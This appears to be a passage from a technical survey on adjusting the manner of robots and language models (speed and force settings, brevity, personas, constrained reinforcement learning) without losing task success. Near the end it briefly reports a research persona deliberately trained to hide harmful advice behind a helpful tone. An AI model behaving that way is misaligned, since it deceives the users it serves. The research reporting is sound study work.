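The methods so far treat all users as having the same preference. Suppose 21 of 30 people like a brisk robot and 9 like a cautious one. A reward model trained on all their choices learns that brisk runs are preferred about 70% of the time, and a robot trained to maximise that reward is brisk with everyone, including the nine who wanted caution.

A separate robot controller for each person would avoid this, but each person supplies only a few labels, and every controller needs testing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of medical powered leg exoskeletons, for which US rules require software validation and clinical evaluation. As a compromise, their method, PREC, trains one controller for each of a few groups of similar users.

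PREC first learns a general description of the robot's movements from everyone's recordings, without using the labels. It then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels and retraining each group's reward model on its members' labels. The retraining also includes everyone else's labels at 5% weight, so that a small group's model has more data to learn from.

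Kim, Lee and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking or running bodies with 30 scripted users, programs that labelled short clips of movement good or bad. Each user gave different weights to three features, which for two of the bodies were energy use, stable posture and regular gait. The users labelled 50 or 100 clips each. With error-free labels, dividing the users into three or five groups gave higher satisfaction than one shared controller or 30 individual ones, both on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. The shared reward model had to fit conflicting labels, while each individual model had too few labels to learn from.

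Grouping still left some users badly served. On Ant, the four-legged body, average satisfaction was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30%. These figures combine the results for two, three and five groups.

PREC deals with disagreement, but its labels still mix manner with success. The clips came from random, mediocre and expert controllers, and stable posture was one of the features for every robot body. A "bad" label could therefore mean that the user disliked the gait or that the robot was falling over. A developer who wanted to learn only preferences about manner would first have to remove the failed clips, as de Heuvel and colleagues did. Real people may also be less consistent than scripted users, and Kim, Lee and colleagues leave tests with people and physical robots to future work.

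### Judges that mistake tone for correctness

Many developers ask a language model to grade answers because it is cheaper than asking people, but the model can make the same mistake as a human voter. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites work by Feuer and colleagues in which language-model judges often ranked pleasing answers above factual ones because of style biases.

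A judge with this bias can hide exactly the loss that a developer is looking for. Suppose people have checked 400 answers against reliable references, 100 of each type below, and a judge has graded the same answers:

| Type of answer | Marked correct by the judge |
|---|---|
| Correct and warm | 98 of 100 |
| Correct and curt | 82 of 100 |
| Wrong and warm | 38 of 100 |
| Wrong and curt | 6 of 100 |

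These invented figures give an overall agreement of 84%, but the judge can still score a less accurate assistant higher. If an assistant's curt version is right 80% of the time and training for warmth reduces this to 70%, the judge would pass about 67% of the curt answers (0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 6%) and 80% of the warm ones (0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 38%). The developer would see the pass rate rise by 13 percentage points although accuracy had fallen by 10.

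To catch this, the developer has to compare the judge with human labels separately for each tone and for correct and wrong answers. The labels should come from people who look up the facts, since ordinary preference votes may share the judge's bias. With 100 answers of each type, a rate such as 38% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so detecting small biases requires larger samples.

A more direct test is to rewrite one answer in a warm version and a curt version. The developer has a person confirm that both make the same factual claims, then submits each to the judge separately. If the judge repeatedly passes the warm version and fails the curt one, the developer should replace the judge or give it only the list of claims to grade.

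## Changing manner by instruction or by a built-in setting

The easiest way to change an assistant's manner is to add an instruction to the system prompt, such as "keep answers under 200 words." The developer can delete it if the results are bad. The next easiest is a built-in setting, for which the developer trains the model with an extra input, such as speed, and users then choose its value. Neither method changes the model's weights during use, so either change can be undone immediately.

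The same sentence can be an instruction or a setting, depending on the robot's training. "Perform the task at 1.5x speed" works as a setting if training connected that sentence with faster movement, and is only an instruction otherwise. The lack of such a connection may explain why the robot model π0.5, without training on preferences, satisfied so few of the motion preferences in *LIBERO-PeRM*.

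Deleting an instruction restores the original model exactly, at least in a new conversation, where it has no earlier replies to imitate. The training that creates a built-in setting changes the weights, so the model at its default setting is not exactly the original. A developer therefore also has to compare the two.

### Asking for a shorter answer

In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) measured how well three small open models obey a request for brevity. Each model answered 330 questions, first normally and then with an instruction to cover every part of the request in about 200 words. The instruction reduced total output by 45%, counted in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. The effect varied widely between models, with a reduction of 17.5% for Mistral-7B and 68.4% for Qwen2.5-3B.

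A language model acting as judge scored the shorter answers 8.07 out of 10 on average and the normal ones 8.42. It marked 22% of the shorter answers as incomplete, compared with 15% of the normal ones, but its judgments about which answers had parts missing agreed poorly with a human reader's.

For firmer control, Alyosify and colleagues added a rule that makes the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer. Without restrictions, the rule can stop an answer too early. In one test, Mistral-7B was asked for five examples of a fallacy and stopped in the middle of the third. The finished system, MinimalLM, therefore applies the rule only where a sentence has ended and any code block or bracket is closed. Together with the instruction, it saved 47.6% of tokens, cut off none of 990 answers and scored 8.04, compared with 6.46 for normal answers cut to the same length. A model given the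 limit from the start can plan a short answer, whereas cutting removes whatever comes last, which may be the warning about bleach.

Brevity can also raise accuracy. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Three small models (3 billion weights or fewer) and four large ones (32 to 405 billion) then attempted these 115 problems under three prompts. For a maths problem, the normal prompt contained only the problem and the word "Solution". In the brief prompt, Hakim asked for a solution in under 50 words showing only the essential steps or, for multiple-choice questions, the letter and one sentence of explanation. In the last prompt, Hakim asked for the answer alone.

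| Prompt | Median length, large models | Accuracy, large models | Accuracy, small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 197 tokens | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| Brief | 78 tokens | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| Answer only | 57 tokens | 61.7% | 69.5% |

The effect varied by subject. With the brief prompt, the small models' lead shrank from 71 points to 19 on school science and from 56 to 22 on common sense. On primary-school maths a lead of 13 points became a deficit of 8, and on harder science and maths a lead of 27 became a deficit of 16. These are the reversals in Hakim's title, but they rest on 13 and 11 problems respectively, and a deficit of 8 points on 13 problems amounts to one problem. On reading comprehension the lead hardly moved. Hakim suggests that reading questions need elaboration, but the normal prompt for those questions already called for only "Yes" or "No", while the brief one allowed ten words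 and a reason.

A bigger problem with the 26-point gain is that Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly with the normal prompt, and almost any new prompt is likely to help on problems chosen that way. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, since the small models lost only 3 points even though they were chosen for doing well. But the experiment doesn't show how brevity affects results on the other 1,370 problems, including the 715 on which large models normally do better. The answer format may also explain some of the gain, because the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice, and the brief multiple-choice prompt told models to give the letter.

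If a length setting is meant to change only the manner of an answer, a large gain in accuracy is as much a warning as a large loss, because either one means that the setting also changes how often the model is right.

### When words are padding and when they are the work

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, and it can use everything it has already written, so it can work out an answer in the text that comes before it. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 408. If the developer forbids writing the first two steps, the model has to get from the question to 408 in one go. Text after the answer can't help the model reach it, although the user may still need that text, such as a warning.

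Working also gives the model more chances to slip. Suppose a model that answers at once is right with probability p. Suppose that with n written steps it is right only if every step is, and that each step is right with probability q. Then writing the steps out helps when

qⁿ > p

If q is 0.98, five steps all succeed 90% of the time and thirty steps 55% of the time. On a hard problem with p = 0.3, both beat answering at once. On an easy one with p = 0.8, five steps still do better than answering at once, but thirty do worse. Hakim's large models fit this pattern, since they did best with a little working. The formula underestimates how often models that correct their own mistakes will succeed, so long working is less risky for them.

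Words before the answer are padding if the model would be just as accurate without them, and a developer can only find out by removing them and testing. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate extra words from extra reasoning in models that answer questions about images. They compared three kinds of model, each at about 2 billion and 4 billion weights. The first, which their company DatologyAI had trained on data selected to be concise and correct, averaged 30 to 40 tokens per response. The second had the same design but ordinary training data, and averaged nearly 60 tokens without reasoning step by step. The third, Qwen3.5, reasons step by step and averaged 169 tokens at the smaller size and 1,284 at the larger.

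The wordier model without reasoning was less accurate than the concise one in all eight groups of skills, at both sizes. Qwen3.5, which used reasoning, did better. At the smaller size, it beat the concise model by at least 2 points in four groups, including by 17 points in maths. At the larger size, it did so only in reading text and documents, and the concise model led by at least 2 points in four groups.

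These are differently trained models, not one model told to be brief, and the company was testing its own method. When Leavitt and colleagues adjusted for answer length, the concise model was still 17.6 points more accurate than its wordier counterpart. The better training data therefore probably explain most of the gap, and the extra words did not make up for the worse data.

Whether extra words help also depends on the goal. When describing images, the larger Qwen3.5 mentioned more of the things being tested for than the concise model did (80.5% against 73.8%), but fewer of its descriptions passed a check for unsupported claims (93.2% against 96.4%). In another comparison, the smaller concise model's descriptions were 59% shorter than its wordier twin's and contained 19% fewer invented details. The concise model made fewer errors only because it wrote less. It invented about 2 details per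 1,000 characters, against about 1 for the wordier model, although Leavitt and colleagues call the two rates similar.

Many current assistants reason separately before writing a reply, so a developer can shorten the reply without changing the reasoning. This comes close to changing only the manner, though even a limit on replies can go wrong, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. A speed setting that makes the assistant reason less removes steps that some answers depend on, so the success rate may stay the same on easy questions but fall on hard ones. OpenAI's reasoning effort setting works this way, and Leavitt and colleagues report that moving it from medium to high lengthens the output about 1.6 times. A menu should describe the lower value as "faster, but less reliable on hard questions", since a user who picks "quick" may think it affects only the waiting time.

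### Asking for a personality

Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to raise or lower each trait in five models, including GPT-4.1, then gave the models standard tests. To lower conscientiousness, they told the model to respond in a way that matched ten descriptions, including "extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and "extremely negligent, and extremely careless".

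They also reworded the prompts for high and low conscientiousness in several ways and averaged the results:

| Test | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| Rejecting common false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| Everyday moral judgments (ETHICS) | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| First answer correct, before a challenge | 82.9% | 75.6% |
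| Answer changed after a challenge | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The size of the effect is uncertain. According to the study's main text, low conscientiousness reduced three models' scores on safety tasks by 20 to 40 points compared with a neutral prompt. But in the averages, no accuracy score differs by more than 15 points, even between low and high conscientiousness. Fitz and colleagues also count lower scores on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons as a loss of safety, although a model that knows less about weapons is arguably safer. The direction of the other results is clear enough.

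To check whether "careless" describes a manner, we can ask whether someone could do the task perfectly while being careless. A pharmacist can be curt or chatty and still give the right dose every time. But a pharmacist who never made or risked a mistake wouldn't be careless, because the word describes a lack of attention to success itself. So a model that gets more answers wrong when prompted to be careless has done what the developer asked. The experiment shows that models can obey a request to perform badly, not that a change of style alone makes them perform worse. "Messy" and "extravagant", which were on the same list, are closer to manners, and testing them without "negligent" and "careless" would be more informative.

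The results for extraversion are harder to dismiss because that prompt used words such as friendly, talkative, energetic and cheerful, none of which concerns accuracy. Scores for rejecting false beliefs fell by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3, while general knowledge scores hardly changed. Many users would choose this manner, though a mild request for cheerfulness may do less harm, since the prompts were extreme and asked the model to play a character during an exam.

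General knowledge scores are also a poor way to detect declines in other areas. When Fitz and colleagues combined low agreeableness and low conscientiousness with high neuroticism, GPT-4.1's score for everyday moral judgments fell by 26 points, while its general knowledge score fell by less than 3.

### A speed setting for a robot arm

A robot model usually moves at the speed of the people who demonstrated its tasks. Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *TempoVLA*, gave π0.5 a speed setting without recording any new demonstrations. Each action of the model is a small movement for the arm to complete in a fixed interval, so larger movements make the arm faster. They re-timed the old demonstrations as follows:

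1. A program cuts each demonstration wherever the arm changes its type of motion, reverses direction, or opens or closes its gripper. The last rule keeps a grasp from blurring into the movements around it.
2. The program writes the desired speed as a fraction q/p. Within each piece, it adds up every q movements in a row and divides the total into p equal ones. For 1.5× speed, three movements of 2 centimetres become two of 3 centimetres. For half speed, one movement of 2 centimetres becomes two of 1 centimetre. Either way, the hand ends up in the same place.
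3. During training, the model receives the re-timed movements together with a sentence stating the speed, placed before the ordinary instruction.

Jing and colleagues also tried two ways of feeding the speed directly into the network, but average success was nearly the same for all three methods, between 96.5% and 96.8%. The training examples apparently mattered much more than the form of the input. They then trained a version on seven speeds and tested it on simulated household tasks:

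| Requested speed | Actual speed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 0.52× | 95.0% |
| 0.75× | 0.76× | 96.3% |
| 1× | 1× | 96.9% |
| 1.25× | 1.19× | 97.4% |
| 1.5× | 1.37× | 97.3% |
| 1.75× | 1.46× | 95.6% |
| 2× | 1.58× | 89.4% |

On these tasks, requested speeds between 0.75× and 1.5× barely affect success, which varies by about 1 point while the actual speed varies by a factor of 1.8. Another version, trained on speeds from 0.25× to 4×, did worse at the extremes. At 0.25×, success was 76%, because the movements were so small that the hand sometimes hovered around an object without ever grasping it. At high speeds, the arm's motor controller couldn't complete the larger movements in time. Requests for 2× and 4× both produced an actual speed of about 1.6×, but success fell from 88% at 2× to 34% at 4× as the hand overshot its targets.

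In tests on a real arm, with ten attempts at each of five tasks per speed, the model succeeded in 88% of attempts at normal speed and 84% at 1.25×. A model trained at a single speed succeeded in 80%. With 50 attempts per figure, these differences could be due to chance. Success was highest, at 96%, when the language model GPT-4o set the speed every few seconds based on the scene, usually to 1× or 1.25× and on average to 1.21×. The speed input contains no information about people, so a separate controller still has to enforce the maximum speed for the arm's current distance from anyone nearby.

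### Weights and force limits for a humanoid

Some preferences concern a balance between two aims. When someone pushes a humanoid robot, it can hold its course firmly or give way. To make this adjustable, a developer can score both, with r₁ for holding course and r₂ for giving way, and use a weighted sum as the reward in reinforcement learning:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

The developer varies the weights w₁ and w₂ at random during training and includes them in the policy's input, so the policy becomes π(a | s, w). One network then learns a range of behaviours, and the user selects among them by setting the weights. (These preference weights are inputs, not the weights inside the network.)

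Suppose a firm response scores 0.9 for holding course and 0.2 for giving way, and a soft response scores 0.6 and 0.8. With preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the firm response wins by 0.76 to 0.64. With 0.4 and 0.6, the soft one wins by 0.72 to 0.48. If these are the only options and the weights add up to 1, the robot switches when w₁, the weight on holding course, crosses two thirds, and moving the slider without crossing that point changes nothing. Switching to the soft response also lowers the score for holding course from 0.9 to 0.6. If the robot is carrying tea along that course, the slider trades success for manner. A developer can prevent this by letting users weight only the manner scores and requiring the robot to arrive with a full cup at every setting.

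A physical unit makes a setting easier to interpret. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a humanoid policy that takes a force limit between 5 and 15 newtons. Five newtons is roughly the weight of half a litre of water. In the model of motion that guides training, an imaginary spring pulls each shoulder, elbow and hand towards its target, and the pull f grows with the distance. The limit τ scales it down:

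f_limited = min(1, τ/|f|) × f

If the spring would pull with 20 newtons and the limit is 5, the factor is 0.25, which reduces the pull to 5 newtons. A pull of 4 newtons stays the same. Training rewards the policy for moving as these limited springs would while simulated contacts push and pull on its arms. The limit changes every five seconds and is part of the policy's input, so the policy learns to behave differently at each value.

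Lu and colleagues chose the range with hugs in mind. Over a contact area of 16 square centimetres, it produces pressures of about 3 to 9 kilopascals. They cite measurements of children's hugs at under 7 kilopascals for soft hugs and about 18 kilopascals for strong ones. They set the limit to 5 newtons for a handshake and recommend higher limits for helping someone out of a chair. They report lower peak forces on a real humanoid than with other controllers, and no loss of task success.

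In a hug, the limit is mostly a matter of taste, but when the robot helps someone stand up, the limit must be high enough to support them. The robot's actual force can still exceed the limit, because the limit applies to the imaginary spring and the policy only learns to imitate the resulting motion. If more than 15 newtons could injure the person, the robot also needs a force sensor and a separate mechanism that makes it let go.

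### Choosing between an instruction and a setting

An instruction is the better choice when people state the preference in words, the model already follows such requests, and an occasional lapse does little harm. This is often true of tone and length. The developer should measure the effect again after every change of model, because an instruction that slightly shortens one model's answers may cut another's by two thirds. Testing late in a conversation is also worthwhile. Fitz and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Li and others in which models followed their instructions less closely as a dialogue went on.

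A built-in setting is worth training when users will often adjust the same quantity and the developer can produce good examples at every value. Re-timing made such examples easy to produce for speed, but no similar arithmetic turns a blunt answer into a tactful one. The developer should also block values outside the trained range. Neither an instruction nor a setting is reliable enough for a requirement such as stopping for a toddler.

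A developer can check whether either method has failed by trying several values on the same held-out tasks and recording the manner requested, the manner that resulted and the success rate. If the resulting manner stops changing with the request, the control has reached its limit, as the arm did above 2×. The manner may even change in the wrong direction, as when Mistral-7B's answer to one maths question grew from 183 tokens to 260 under MinimalLM. The stopping rule can only shorten an answer, so the instruction must have caused the growth, perhaps because the model treated 200 words as a target. If the manner follows the request but the success rate changes too, the control affects more than manner, and the developer has to narrow its range or tell users about the trade-off.

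An average success rate can hide a drop on some kinds of task. At 2× speed, the seven-speed version of TempoVLA succeeded on 97% of tasks that varied the objects but only 79% of those that varied their positions. At normal speed, the figures were 98% and 99%. Adding the speed setting slightly raised average success at normal speed, from 96.7% to 96.9%, but lowered success on the longest tasks from 95.8% to 91.8%, so the robot would fail more often on long tasks even if its owner never changed the speed.

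## Changing manner by training while holding success fixed

TempoVLA learned its speeds from re-timed versions of old demonstrations, but many manners have no such examples. A developer may have no recordings of a robot arm carrying bowls unusually high, but can easily measure the height and use it as a score, which is all reinforcement learning needs. The hard part is rewarding the manner without teaching the robot to neglect the task.

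### When manner outweighs success

Developers usually combine success and manner in a weighted sum, like the humanoid's two aims, with a weight w on manner:

r = (1 − w) × success + w × manner

Suppose training can reach two policies. Policy A succeeds 95% of the time and has an average manner score of 0.2 out of 1. Policy B succeeds only 70% of the time, but its manner score is 0.9. With w = 0.1, A's average reward is 0.875 and B's is 0.72. With w = 0.4, B leads by 0.78 to 0.65. The two are equal when

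0.7w = 0.25(1 − w)

so B wins once w passes about 0.26, and training then produces a robot that fails six times as often. If the developer pays for manner only on successful attempts, the threshold rises to about 0.36 but doesn't disappear. It depends on which policies training can reach, and the developer doesn't know that beforehand.

Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, use this recipe for five simulated care tasks: scratching an itch, brushing teeth, feeding someone, washing them in bed and lifting a weak arm. The simulated person may prefer force and speed within certain ranges, and fewer separate touches. They say manner makes up 40 to 50% of the available reward, but the maximum scores they list imply 50% for scratching and washing and about 29% for the other three. Policy B would win with any of these shares.

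They found no meaningful difference in performance between robots trained with and without preferences. But they measured performance by total reward and did not report success rates separately, so a robot that was gentler but missed more itches could have scored just as well. In tooth brushing, the rewards can favor such a trade. The task reward is highest when the brush presses with 1 newton, while the default preference is for 1.5 to 3.5 newtons. Pressing with 1.5 newtons instead of 1 lowers the brushing reward by about 9% but raises the reward for preferred force from about a third of its maximum to the full amount.

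In a harder test, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained a robot with five simulated people and then paired it with 625 others. Although the robot received each person's preferences as an input, it earned much less reward with the new people, and almost all of the difference came from manner. The original five had unusual preferences because the researchers had picked the people who cared most about speed. The difference shrank when the training group was larger or more typical.

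Even a large weight on safety may not be enough. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a model to plan a car's path in simulations based on real traffic. Three rules (cause no collision, stay on the road, drive in the right direction) each had a quarter of the weight, and the last quarter went to progress, comfort and similar qualities. After training, the share of scenes in which the car stayed on the road fell from 79% to 63%, while its progress score rose from 0.84 to 0.97. When the researchers instead set a target of 99% for each rule, the car stayed on the road in 93% of scenes and its progress score was 0.80.

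### Setting a minimum success rate

With targets like these, training optimizes manner among successful attempts while keeping the success rate above a minimum, p_min, instead of optimizing the weighted sum.

maximise E[manner | success] subject to P(success) ≥ p_min

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the developer turns the condition into a penalty that adjusts itself. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, do this for a robot arm as follows:

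1. A successful attempt earns its manner score. A failed attempt loses λ points, where λ starts at zero.
2. After each round of training, a program measures the success rate p and changes λ by 0.5 × (p_min − p), keeping it between 0 and 10.
3. The next round uses the new λ. Failures therefore become more expensive while success is below the minimum and cheaper while it is above.

With a minimum of 90%, the two policies from the earlier example have these average rewards:

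A: 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05λ = 0.19 − 0.05λ

B: 0.70 × 0.9 − 0.30λ = 0.63 − 0.30λ

At first λ is zero and B has a much higher reward than A. But B's success rate is 20 percentage points below the minimum, so λ rises by 0.1 per round. After 18 rounds it has passed 1.76, and A has the higher reward. Now suppose training can also reach a policy C, with 90% success and a manner score of 0.5. C has the highest reward whenever λ is between 0.9 and 5.2. Its success rate is exactly the minimum, so λ stops changing, and training has found a weight that gives the failure rate the developer chose to accept.

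*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed weights with a constraint of this kind. In one set of simulations, a humanoid robot had to walk at a given speed while imitating a walking style recorded on flat ground. When half the reward was for style, the robot imitated the recording well but failed on stairs and stepping stones. With the constraint, it did about as well at the task as a robot trained without any style reward, and its movements were closer to the recording.

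Wen and colleagues set a minimum on task reward. Because the highest possible reward isn't known beforehand, they first train the robot on the task alone and use its average reward as the reference, which they raise if the robot later does better. The developer chooses what fraction of the reference the robot must keep. In one test, an arm had to reach a target, and the demonstrations showed it following a wavy path. When the arm had to keep all of the reference reward, the demonstrations had no effect. At 90% it picked up some of the style, and at 80%, which allows a loss of up to a fifth of the reference reward, it followed the demonstrations fully.

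### Short answers that must be correct

Girgis and colleagues applied the same idea to brevity. They trained language models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, rewarding short answers while setting minimum rates for correctness and proper format. Their training method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same problem several times and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. These are the results for a model with 7 billion weights:

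| Training | Average length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards, no minimum (a method called GDPO) | 127 tokens | 76.8% |
| Minimum, scores combined before scaling | 120 tokens | 73.1% |
| Minimum, scores scaled before combining | 257 tokens | 88.7% |

The answers in the last row are twice as long and correct much more often, so the model apparently needed much of the extra text for its reasoning.

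The minimum failed in the second row because the developer added correctness and brevity together before GRPO divided the total by its standard deviation within the group. In that order, the score that varies more gets more influence than its weight suggests. For example, suppose correctness has a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2. If one answer in eight is wrong, the standard deviation of correctness is 0.33. If the standard deviation of brevity is 2, brevity has more influence (0.2 × 2 = 0.40) than correctness (0.8 × 0.33 = 0.26). Scaling each score separately before applying the weights removes the distortion. A developer can't see this problem from the weights alone, so it helps to check after training whether the model reached the minimum.

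### Teaching a robot arm to carry things higher

In all these comparisons, the researchers measured success on the kind of task they had used for training. Tcheng and Zhu also measured it on other kinds of tasks. They wanted a simulated robot arm to carry objects higher, which changes how it moves a bowl to a plate but not where the bowl ends up.

They used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion weights that had already learned 130 simulated tasks. They froze the weights and added an adapter with 8 to 384 trainable numbers, each setting the strength of a fixed random pattern of changes to the weights. They trained the adapter on two tasks, putting a bowl on a cabinet and putting a bowl on a plate, and held out eight other tasks with the same objects on the same table. The original model succeeded on 96% of its attempts at those eight, so any decline from that rate would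 be a regression.

The manner score for an attempt was

style = (h − h₀)/s

Here h is the average height of the robot's hand while it carries the object, h₀ is the original model's median height on that task, and s is the range covered by the middle 90% of the original model's heights, about 22 millimetres on both trained tasks. A score of 1 therefore means carrying the bowl about 22 millimetres higher than the original model's median. Tcheng and Zhu gave more weight in h to moments when the hand was moving sideways quickly, because otherwise the robot could have raised its score by lifting the bowl and holding it still.

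They trained each size of adapter in two ways, both with a minimum success rate of 90%. One was GRPO, with the self-adjusting penalty described above. The other was an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, which tries 24 variations of the trainable numbers at a time and moves towards the best ones. Its penalty is fixed at 10 times the shortfall in success, so falling ten percentage points below the minimum cancels one point of style, or 22 millimetres of height. Below the minimum, this fixed penalty makes the score a weighted sum of style and success again, so a variation that carries the bowl 30 millimetres higher at 80% success beats one that stays at 90%.

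They also tried two methods without training. One put the word "high" before the instruction. The other was a form of activation steering, which held 20 of the model's internal signals associated with "up" at a fixed strength of 10 or 20 while the robot worked. The table shows these baselines and some of the trained adapters, with style scores converted to millimetres:

| Change | Extra height, trained tasks | Success, trained tasks | Success, held-out tasks |
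|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 mm | 99% | 96% |
| The word "high" | 2 mm | 100% | 96% |
| "Up" signals at 10 | −7 mm | 88% | 63% |
| "Up" signals at 20 | no successful runs | 0% | 2% |
| Evolution, 8 numbers | 5 mm | 97% | 91% |
| Evolution, 256 numbers | 127 mm | 92% | 24% |
| GRPO, 8 numbers | 4 mm | 95% | 64% |
| GRPO, 128 numbers | 39 mm | 89% | 76% |
| GRPO, 256 numbers | 65 mm | 93% | 54% |
| GRPO, 384 numbers | 70 mm | 88% | 37% |

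The prompt had almost no effect, and the activation baseline lowered the bowl or stopped the robot from working. Training raised the bowl by several centimetres. The success constraint mostly worked on the two trained tasks, where 15 of the 16 adapters succeeded on at least 88% of attempts. But the adapters that raised the bowl most reduced success on held-out tasks from 96% to 24% with the evolutionary search and to 37% with GRPO.

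The new manner did carry over to a similar held-out task, putting the bowl on the stove. On that task, the evolutionary adapter with 256 numbers carried the bowl 74 millimetres higher and succeeded 80% of the time. Its average success rate on the other seven held-out tasks was therefore only about 16%. The GRPO adapter of the same size carried the bowl 54 millimetres higher and succeeded 98% of the time on the stove task, and averaged about 48% success on the other seven. Tcheng and Zhu report that the style transferred only weakly to tasks with a wine bottle or several steps.

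A success constraint protects only the tasks on which the developer measures success. The training score did not depend on the wine bottle, so training could make the robot worse at handling it without lowering that score. Tcheng and Zhu also left out a penalty that many developers add to GRPO to discourage the model from departing too far from its original behaviour. If a developer trains the tea-carrying robot to move more smoothly and the constraint counts only full cups delivered in an empty room, nothing in the training preserves the robot's ability to stop for the toddler. The developer would need to test that ability separately and set a minimum success rate for it. The mixed training of π0.5 described earlier probably preserved ordinary tasks because the mixture included them.

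Keeping the adapter small didn't prevent success from falling. With only 8 trainable parameters, GRPO raised height by 4 millimetres but lowered held-out success by 32 points.

### Using part of the change

Much of this loss turned out to be avoidable without further training. The adapter adds a change ΔW to the frozen weights W, and the developer can multiply that change by a factor α before adding it:

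W_new = W + αΔW

The factor α scales the trained change, from none at α = 0 (the original model) to all of it at α = 1. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled the 256-parameter GRPO adapter to α = 0.6, the model carried the bowl 32 millimetres higher than the original did, about half the 65-millimetre gain at full strength. Held-out success rose from 54% at full strength to 93%, which cut the loss relative to the original model from 42 points to 3.

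Scaling also changes which adapter is best. At full strength, the evolutionary search with 256 numbers gained almost twice as much height as GRPO. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled both adapters until held-out success was 90%, GRPO kept about 36 millimetres of extra height and the evolutionary search about 10. As they increased α, the GRPO adapter gained height quickly while held-out success was still high, but the evolutionary one gained most of its height only after held-out success had fallen a long way.

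Larger adapters also helped, even though they can do a lot of damage. When the overall change to the weights was the same size, doubling the number of trainable parameters increased the height gain by about 43% with GRPO and 17% with the evolutionary search, at similar held-out success. This may be because a larger adapter gives training more directions to choose from, including some that raise the bowl with less disturbance. The comparison between the two methods is less certain, because Tcheng and Zhu ran each configuration only once and the evolutionary search used 2.4 to 4.8 times as many attempts. They also worked only in simulation.

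If a developer tries several values of α and picks the one that does best on the held-out tasks, the 93% is a slightly optimistic forecast for other tasks, and the final check needs a fresh set of tasks. There may also be no acceptable value of α if the skill that matters most is among the first to decline.

### Training a character into a language model

Language-model developers often want a whole personality, which is harder to score than the height of a bowl. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a method for this and applied it to three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They trained 11 personas, among them sarcastic, poetic, remorseful, loving and "flourishing", a candid assistant that puts the good of humanity first. One persona was deliberately misaligned and hid harmful advice behind a helpful tone. The method has three stages:

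1. The developer writes about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona's list, for instance, includes being unafraid to tease gently.
2. A larger model plays the persona and answers a set of questions, and the model in training answers them in its ordinary way. Training then makes answers like the larger model's more likely and answers like the ordinary ones less likely.
3. The trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. These become examples for supervised fine-tuning.

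No stage includes a success constraint. The training changes only an adapter, as in the robot experiment.

A character instilled by training lasts better than one set by a system prompt. When Maiya and colleagues told models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, models with only a prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant, while trained ones mostly stayed in character. A judge model also found the trained Llama more coherent than the prompted one in 89% of comparisons, but the trained Gemma more coherent in only 57%.

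To see what the training did to competence, they gave three of the personas five standard tests: rejecting common false beliefs, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing a sensible continuation of a text, school science and general knowledge. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model and persona | False beliefs | Pronouns | School science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
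| Llama 3.1, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1, loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1, misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training has little or no effect on general capabilities, except for the misaligned persona. Most of the scores support this, but Qwen's score for rejecting false beliefs fell by about 7 points with both the loving and the flourishing persona. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This test is the closest of the five to measuring a safety-relevant skill. Qwen's score on pronouns rose by more than 10 points, so an average over the tests would hide the decline. The other two models showed no such drop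 with the loving persona, and Gemma's score for rejecting false beliefs rose a little.

The tests also never require the loving assistant to tell a worried user something unwelcome in its own words, which is where manner would most plausibly interfere with accuracy. They only compare the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers. None of the other eight personas, including the sycophantic and impulsive ones, took these tests. The Oxford models trained for warmth did make more errors, so we can't assume that every kind of character training will cause only a small loss of accuracy.

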